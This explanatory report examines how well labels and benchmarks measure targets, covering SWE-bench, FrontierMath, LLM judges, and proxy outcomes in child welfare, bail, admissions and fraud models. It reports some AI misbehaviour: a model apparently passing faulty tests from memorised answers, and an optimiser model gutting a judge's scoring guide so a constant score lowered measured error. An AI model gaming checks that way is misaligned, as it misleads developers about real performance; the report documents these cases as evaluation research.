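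METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these tests with human review. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them where each change came from. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68 per cent of them, although the projects had already merged them all.

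METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

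The adjustment treats the maintainers' rejection of human fixes as noise that affects AI changes equally. It also depends on only 47 cases, so the 68 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. For this reason METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

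Acceptance by a project is a proxy too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged a smaller share of pull requests from AI agents than from people (91.0 per cent). Most rejections, however, were due to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) analysed 600 rejected requests from agents and attributed only 99 of them (17 per cent) to failed builds or tests. Others duplicated existing work, added unwanted features or lacked a required licence agreement.

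Merged requests can be equally misleading, because reviewers sometimes add their own corrections before accepting them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 requests that the outcome alone is not enough to assess an agent. METR's design avoids much of this problem because its maintainers gave reasons and judged each change as the agent submitted it.

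### Faults in the answer keys

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem, for example, is to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation. Its tests require a function called get_annotation, but that name is not in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description did not specify, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

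OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, where faults are likely to be more common, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more.

METR's maintainers seem to contradict this. They reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change on only one. But OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a valid solution, while the maintainers judged particular failed changes, many of which may have been bad anyway. The two groups also reviewed different problems, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard ones.

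If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could score above about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. However, a model that has seen the answers can pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release that introduced that parameter. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions.

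OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew this advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The other 445 tasks weren't reviewed this closely, so the estimate omits any broken tasks that the filter missed.

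Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass. Incomplete tests were the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. If the 30 per cent of tasks that were broken had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above 70 per cent. The best model had already scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

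Expert authors make mistakes as well. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a second version in June that addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. An earlier changelog, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, mentions a public sample problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the problem as worded rather than the one its author intended.

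Wrong answer keys lower scores but preserve the ranking if they affect all models equally. This may have happened with FrontierMath. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency blog post, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction and that the rankings stayed much the same. The ranking can change if one model is more likely than another to reproduce the wrong answers.

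| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 90 sound questions | 86 | 84 |
| Right answers to the 10 faulty questions | 9 | 4 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 0 | 6 |
| True score | 95 | 88 |
| Recorded score | 86 | 90 |

Model B may have seen the published answers during training, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. Either way, it ranks first on the benchmark although it is the worse model. Nine of model A's 14 recorded failures are correct answers.

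### Does a benchmark measure the ability it names?

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key may lack construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. They separate the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and the scoring method. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the scoring method checks whether the final answer matches the key exactly.

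Of the 445 benchmark papers, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed, and only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

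Many benchmarks took at least some of their questions from readily available sources, such as existing exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

Two people independently assessed 46 of the papers in the review, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, particularly for questions that call for judgement, such as whether a definition is contested. A benchmark may also be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity, but readers then have to trust that the score reflects the ability it is meant to measure.

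In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to estimate that connection from the scores themselves. Psychologists often use latent factor models, which explain the correlations between many test scores by a few unobserved abilities. For example, if people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, the method explains this by a shared verbal ability. Larger language models do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" the method finds in them is largely a measure of size. The same thing would happen with schoolchildren of different ages, because their shoe size and vocabulary both increase as they grow.

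Kearns proposes a two-step model in which a language model's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. The two-step model fitted a large set of public benchmark results better than the ordinary factor model and removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method from computer science that relates scores to size but ignores measurement error.

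Kearns suggests that combining many flawed benchmarks can give a good estimate of an ability because their flaws average out. This works only if the flaws are unrelated. If most mathematics benchmarks take their problems from the same websites, and models have seen those websites in training, the combined estimate will partly reflect memorised answers. Estimates from doctors who trained together have the same weakness.

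### Language models as judges

Checking a long answer by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model to do it and treat its output as the label. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used a language model as a judge for at least part of their scoring.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied the automatic judges that score answers to Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. A mathematician first reviewed all the problems. The team edited 647 and marked 247 as unsuitable for automatic scoring, for example because a figure was missing or the task was to write a proof. On one problem with a missing figure, GPT-5 replied that it couldn't work out the perimeter without the figure, and the judge marked the reply as incorrect.

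The team then had two judges, the benchmark's original Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, score five models on the remaining 4,181 problems. Changing the judge changed the ranking and moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The effect was largest on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another about 4 points higher.

Two mathematicians checked which judge was right in 100 of the 338 cases where the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. The benchmark itself was at fault in 14 cases, and Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 per cent of the rest. Its errors were mostly failures to recognise that two differently written answers were equivalent, even when they differed only in whether a fraction was simplified. This is strong evidence against Omni-Judge but weaker evidence for GPT-5 mini, because the sample contains no cases where both judges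 made the same mistake.

A better judge model can't make up for a wrong answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but m = 9 and n = 2 also work, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but the judge, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct.

These results suggest that a capable judge agrees well with experts when it only has to compare an answer with a sound reference. Agreement is weaker when the question requires more judgement. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to decide which papers met their basic criteria, and its F1 score against human decisions was 0.84 on a sample of 50. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' view of what was wrong with a task overlapped with the agents' in 74 per cent of cases. The figures use different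 measures, so they can't be compared directly.

Code quality is even harder to judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using language models to judge contracts and code. The models tended to overrate code with tidy structure, clear names and helpful comments, and to miss faults that would appear only when the program ran.

Wahi's attempt to measure such errors also shows how hard it is to establish ground truth without a model as judge. The code benchmark had 54 directories with quality scores from 1 to 5, and senior engineers scored only 15 of them. Wahi's team tuned a strong model on those 15 until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to score the other 39. Its average error on those 39 could be larger, because it wasn't tuned on them. For them, a judge's "accuracy" is its agreement with another language model.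 Wahi acknowledges this and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

Weak labels do more damage when a program optimises against them. In an early version of the project, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, the software filled in a 3 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the system adopted the new instructions. A constant guess near the middle of the scale often does well under absolute loss. The result means that the original judge had been less accurate than a constant score of 3, which comparing the two at the start would have shown.

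In the contract project, human reviewers supplied the reference labels, but the software that loaded the labels reversed some of them. The optimiser then deleted correct compliance rules to match a wrong label. A hand-checked sample like the one in the earlier chatbot example will understate a judge's error once an optimiser has changed the system in ways that exploit the judge's mistakes.

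## How can a mismatch be found before and after a model is put to use?

Developers can notice some mismatches before they train a model, while others appear only after staff have used it for months. Checking a sample of labels by hand can expose bad ones, but only once the labels exist. Each check finds only some kinds of mismatch.

### Questions to ask before building

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the oracle test, which requires only time. A team imagines a model that predicts its label perfectly. For example, suppose the staff of a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and the label is whether anyone reports the child again within six months. The perfect model would give a low score to a child whose parents are violent but whose neighbours never call again, and a high score to a child whose hostile neighbour keeps calling without cause.

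Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) suggest in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that developers write down what they would ask an oracle who knew the future, then list how the available labels differ from the oracle's answer. For the hotline, the question is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records contain two possible labels, a second report and the child's removal from home, and both differ from the oracle's answer. Any family can be reported again, whether or not it was investigated, but people are more likely to re-report poor families and families of colour, whatever the real risk. Removal is a more serious event, but it can only follow an investigation, so the label is missing for families whom staff decided not to investigate.

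They also ask whether experts accept the label as a measure of the target, whether it agrees with any established measure, whether it can be told apart from related concepts, and whether it predicts later events that should follow from the target. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the last of these for the Allegheny screening tool, which predicts removal from home. They found that children with high scores were also at greater risk of a later hospital visit for an injury. This supports removal as a label for physical harm, but less so for neglect, which may never bring a child to hospital.

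Developers also have to describe how the cases in their data differ from those the model will be used on. In one hypothetical answer, a state's records run from 2015 to 2020, but in 2019 the state began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. Most of the records therefore date from before the change, when the hotline received fewer calls, and probably different kinds of calls.

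Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a yes-or-no checklist of steps to complete before release, because such a checklist presupposes that the model will be released. They offer only an outline, which they had not yet tried out with practitioners. Its main weakness is that it depends on what the participants can think of. Predicting cost was standard practice for health-risk algorithms, so a team of insurers might well have approved it. Participants would usually miss shortcuts and leakage too, because these come from details of the data.

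### Scoring one model on several labels

Once a model is built, an evaluator can score it against every plausible label in the records. Coston does this for a model that a law school might use to choose applicants. Its inputs are undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores, and its training label is whether a student's first-year grades were above the median.

| Outcome | AUROC | Squared error |
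|---|---|---|
| First-year grades (training label) | 0.63 | 0.238 |
| Overall law school grades | 0.65 | 0.232 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.248 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 | 0.246 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.264 |

The model has a higher AUROC for separating white students from others than for predicting any measure of success, but its squared error is lower for both kinds of grades than for race. The results differ because half of the students have first-year grades above the median, so the model's probabilities centre on 0.5, whereas 93 per cent of the students are white. The predictions therefore rank students by race well but are numerically far from the race labels.

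Scoring a model against several labels shows whether a conclusion depends on which one is used, but it can't reveal an error that all the labels share. Here, all three measures of success may depend on which law school a student attended, and an admissions office wants to know how an applicant would do at its own school.

### How wrong would the label have to be?

When there is only one label, and people suspect it is biased but don't know by how much, they can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how large the error would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

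Suppose the hotline's model flags some families, and callers report 30 per cent of the flagged families again but only 10 per cent of the others. Does this mean that children in flagged families are at greater risk of harm? Write h for the share of children who suffer harm, s for the share of harmed children whom callers report again, and w for the share of unharmed children whom they report again. With r for the rate of second reports, the same correction as for an imperfect reference standard gives

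h = (r − w) / (s − w).

The table applies this formula to the two groups under four sets of assumptions.

| s, flagged / others | w, flagged / others | Harmed, flagged | Harmed, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 5% / 5% | 45% | 9% |
| 60% / 60% | 15% / 5% | 33% | 9% |
| 60% / 60% | 27% / 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% / 30% | 15% / 5% | 20% | 20% |

Varying one assumption at a time can make a conclusion look safer than it is. If callers notice harm equally often in flagged and other families, the conclusion fails only when they make unfounded reports about flagged families more than five times as often as about others, which someone who knows the hotline might consider implausible. But if callers also notice harm more often in flagged families, perhaps because those families see more social workers, a threefold difference in unfounded reports is enough for the conclusion to fail.

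Similar methods exist for decisions that depended on unrecorded information. They give a range for each prediction instead of a single number, as Coston and colleagues note. All these methods cover only the errors an analyst thought to include.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Coston proposes a formal test for one kind of mismatch, in which a model mainly predicts something it should not. The analyst names one or more permissible labels, which are reasonable stand-ins for the target, and one impermissible label. For an admissions model the impermissible label might be race, and for a tool that diagnoses depression it might be chronic pain, which often accompanies depression but needs different treatment. A sound model may predict the impermissible label to some extent, because that label may be correlated with the target. The test therefore requires only that it predict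 the permissible labels better. It has four steps:

1. Calibrate the model to each label separately. Using held-out cases, the analyst fits a curve that converts the model's score into a probability of that label. Without this step, a model trained on a label that applies to half of the students would seem bad at predicting one that applies to 93 per cent, however much its scores revealed about it.
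2. Calculate each person's loss on every label, using fresh cases and either squared error or log loss.
3. Compare the losses. The criterion is that the expected loss on the impermissible label be higher than on every permissible one. With one permissible label, the analyst tests the differences between each person's two losses. With several, the analyst ranks the labels for each person from lowest loss to highest, averages the rank of the impermissible label, and compares this average with the results of shuffling the losses at random.
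4. Declare a pass only if the result would be unlikely for a model that predicts the impermissible label as well as the others. Anything else is inconclusive, since the sample may simply be too small.

The law school model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four labels for 45.7 per cent of students, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted label for 91 per cent of students. Coston also tested a version that was penalised during training for revealing race, and it did not pass either.

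The result for race needs careful interpretation, because log loss depends on how common a label is, even after calibration. A model with no information about individual students would give each of them a 93 per cent chance of being white, and its average log loss would be about 0.25. For first-year grades, it would give everyone a 50 per cent chance, and its loss would be 0.69. Even random scores would therefore seem to predict race better than they predict grades. The AUROC of 0.89 is better evidence that the original model tracks race, because it doesn't depend on how common a label is. In the version trained to hide race, the scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than with any measure of success, so the rarity of non-white students in the data may explain much of that version's failure.

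Averaging the ranks is also a weaker test than the stated criterion. If race ranked third out of four for every student, its average rank would be 3, above the 2.5 expected by chance. The model would pass even though it predicted race better than one of the permissible labels.

Coston's second example uses data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. The permissible label was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible labels were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass the test for either impermissible label. Its AUROC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for youth and 0.68 for race, so it ranked defendants by all three about equally well. The comparison with youth has the same weakness as the comparison with race in the law school data, because youth is the rarer label. Among the tenth of defendants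 with the highest scores, police re-arrested 73 per cent, but only 33 per cent were under 25.

COMPAS narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. A slightly different sample could have produced a pass, but that would have meant little, because the data leave out defendants whom judges detained and re-arrest may itself reflect racial differences in policing. The test also assumes that the labels treated as permissible really are, and it checks only the impermissible labels that someone names. A health algorithm that predicts cost might pass the test for race and still understate how ill Black patients are.

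### Trying the model where people will use it

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that many local agencies lack the data or staff to build their own models, so they buy one or adopt a public one whose published figures come from other populations. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

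Local validation, or testing a model on an institution's own past cases, would expose this problem. It also exposes shortcuts that fail locally, but not errors in the local labels.

In silent running, the model scores live cases but staff don't see the results. Two of the 2026 studies of Epic's sepsis model used this method. Solozobov (2026) reports in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that large payment processors routinely run a new fraud model alongside the old one before switching. Silent running can expose leakage that isn't visible in old records, such as a test result that appears in the finished record but reaches the computer hours after the prediction. Because staff don't see the scores, the model can't influence the outcomes used to judge it, but silent running also can't show what staff would do with the scores.

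### Why accuracy does not measure benefit

Liu and colleagues argue that using a predictive model in a public institution is a change of policy, and that evaluators should judge it as one. A prediction helps someone only if it changes a decision and the new decision leads to a better outcome.

Suppose a hospital's model correctly flags 100 patients. Doctors are already treating 70 of them and ignore the alerts for another 20. The last 10 receive a treatment they would otherwise have missed, and it helps one in five, so the model benefits 2 patients. A better model might correctly flag 110 patients, but if doctors already knew about the extra 10, the benefit would still be 2. Accuracy measures don't measure what doctors already know, whether they respond, or how well the treatment works.

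Staff can ignore even a well-designed tool. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a program that recommended the best employment scheme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely disregarded it. The program estimated how much each scheme would help, which is closer to the right target than a forecast of who will stay unemployed.

Comparing outcomes before and after an institution adopts a model is unreliable, because the institution often makes other changes at the same time. New Jersey introduced an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017 as part of an effort to rely less on cash bail, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 per cent. They also warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

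A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing which people or staff get the model. Georgia State University ran a six-year trial of MAAPS, an advising programme that uses student data. The programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, or about one extra graduate for every 14 students in it. By contrast, an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that the system had little or no effect.

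The Georgia State result is good evidence that the programme helped students there. It doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, because the students also received advising. To find out, the university would have needed a third group with equally intensive advising but no predictions. Trials are also slow. After six years, a university may have replaced the software it was testing, and a lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

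### When labels arrive months late

Once a model is in use, the obvious check is to compare its predictions with what happens. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. For card fraud, it lasts the days or weeks until customers notice charges they did not make. For medical outcomes, it can last years. Regulated banks also need time to approve a new model, so confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

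During the blind period, banks can watch the inputs and the scores. A common indicator, the population stability index, divides scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band during development (e) with the share now (a). It adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over the bands, and many banks treat a total above 0.2 as a significant shift. With two bands, if the share of high scores doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, the index is 0.2 × ln 2 − 0.2 × ln 0.75, or 0.196, which is just below that threshold. Solozobov objects that such thresholds come from habit and have no known error rates. They can also raise false alarms, since a bank may gain many new customers without its model becoming less accurate.

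Solozobov tested a combination of such indicators on about 590,000 card transactions, introducing artificial changes and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The indicators detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which the inputs stayed the same and their relationship to fraud changed. No method that uses only the inputs could detect this second kind of change, which fraudsters cause when they learn to imitate ordinary purchases. The indicators may also miss some input changes in practice, because real changes may be smaller or more gradual than the ones Solozobov designed.

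Another method estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives each of 100 transactions a 90 per cent chance of fraud, the estimate is 90 frauds. Suppose fraudsters change their tactics and only 60 of these transactions are now fraudulent. The model's probabilities are the same as before, so the estimate is still 90, and the bank will see no problem until the labels arrive.

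A quicker label can shorten the wait if someone has checked it against the slow one. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta does this for experiments whose main outcome, nonpayment, takes more than 60 days to settle. The team built a model to predict that outcome immediately, then tested it on 22 finished experiments containing 27 comparisons between versions of a product. The predicted effects explained 82 per cent of the variation in the actual effects and were in the same direction in 23 of the 27 comparisons. Predictions for individual cases were much less precise. The team now uses the quick estimate to decide whether a change helps or harms, but waits for the real outcome when it needs to know by how much. Darmon and colleagues altered their figures slightly to protect confidential data.

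The first labels to arrive are rarely a random sample. A bank soon learns the truth about transactions it investigates, but it investigates mostly those its model flagged. Meta had a similar problem when it estimated how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts and found that 31.9 per cent were scams, but the accounts came from a queue of mostly suspicious cases. Weighting the accounts to resemble the whole platform reduced the estimate to 3.0 per cent.

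Meta had hoped to replace the experts with one of three cheaper raters, two of them language models. After the weighting, these raters caught only 17 to 32 per cent of the scams, and Meta rejected all three. Prediction-powered inference did not solve the problem. It gave 10.7 per cent when applied to one of the raters, because it assumes that the experts' cases represent the whole platform. Even the figure of 3.0 per cent is uncertain, since a few accounts made up most of the total weight.

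### Should some tasks not be posed as prediction?

All these checks assume that prediction is a sensible way to make the decision. Wang and colleagues dispute this for predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. An example is admitting college applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. A fixed minimum test score does not qualify because nothing is learned from data, and a model that imitates past admissions officers does not qualify because it does not predict a future outcome.

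Wang and colleagues raise seven objections. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, labels differ from targets, training data differ from the cases in use, and many life outcomes are hard to predict. If two groups have different rates of the outcome, a calibrated model generally can't have the same false positive rate for both. People need a way to contest decisions, and a proper appeals process uses up much of the time that automation saves. Finally, people change their behavior in response to the score. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by how long patients were likely to live after a transplant. They argue that this would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their kidneys, because patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant.

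Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the health-cost algorithm. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. Some of this evidence is circumstantial, often because developers had disclosed little, so the objections are better supported for some systems than for others. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm.

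They illustrate the argument with an imaginary state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but the model favours applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods, families can't plan for when a child will be able to drive, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. The example is persuasive partly because the existing rule does well in these respects, since everyone knows what it is and eventually meets it.

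Johnson and Zhang defend predictive models on the grounds that other rules are worse. They describe how governments decide who gets help by combining crude categories, such as income below a cut-off, to pursue goals that nobody has stated precisely. Interest groups get their favoured categories added, and agencies seldom test whether the rules work. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but reply that agencies could test their rules, and that formulas simple enough to calculate by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

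Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case in which someone could choose the best intervention without causal knowledge. Choosing the best intervention is a demanding standard, since a forecast can improve on current practice without identifying the best action.

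Liu and colleagues, including all four people who wrote "Against Predictive Optimization", ask what would happen without the model. In a bail court, the alternative is the judge's own discretion, which may be more or less biased than the algorithm. Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that a prediction used to distribute social goods must be able to serve as a public reason, meaning one that people can broadly accept as a plausible basis for action. They also argue that the choice of statistical method affects whether it can.

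Comparing a model with existing practice is fairer than comparing it with an ideal, but the comparison also needs a label to score both against. If the hotline judged its call workers and its model by how well each predicted second reports, the model would have an advantage because it was trained to predict those reports. A call worker who correctly recognised a child in danger would get no credit if nobody called again.
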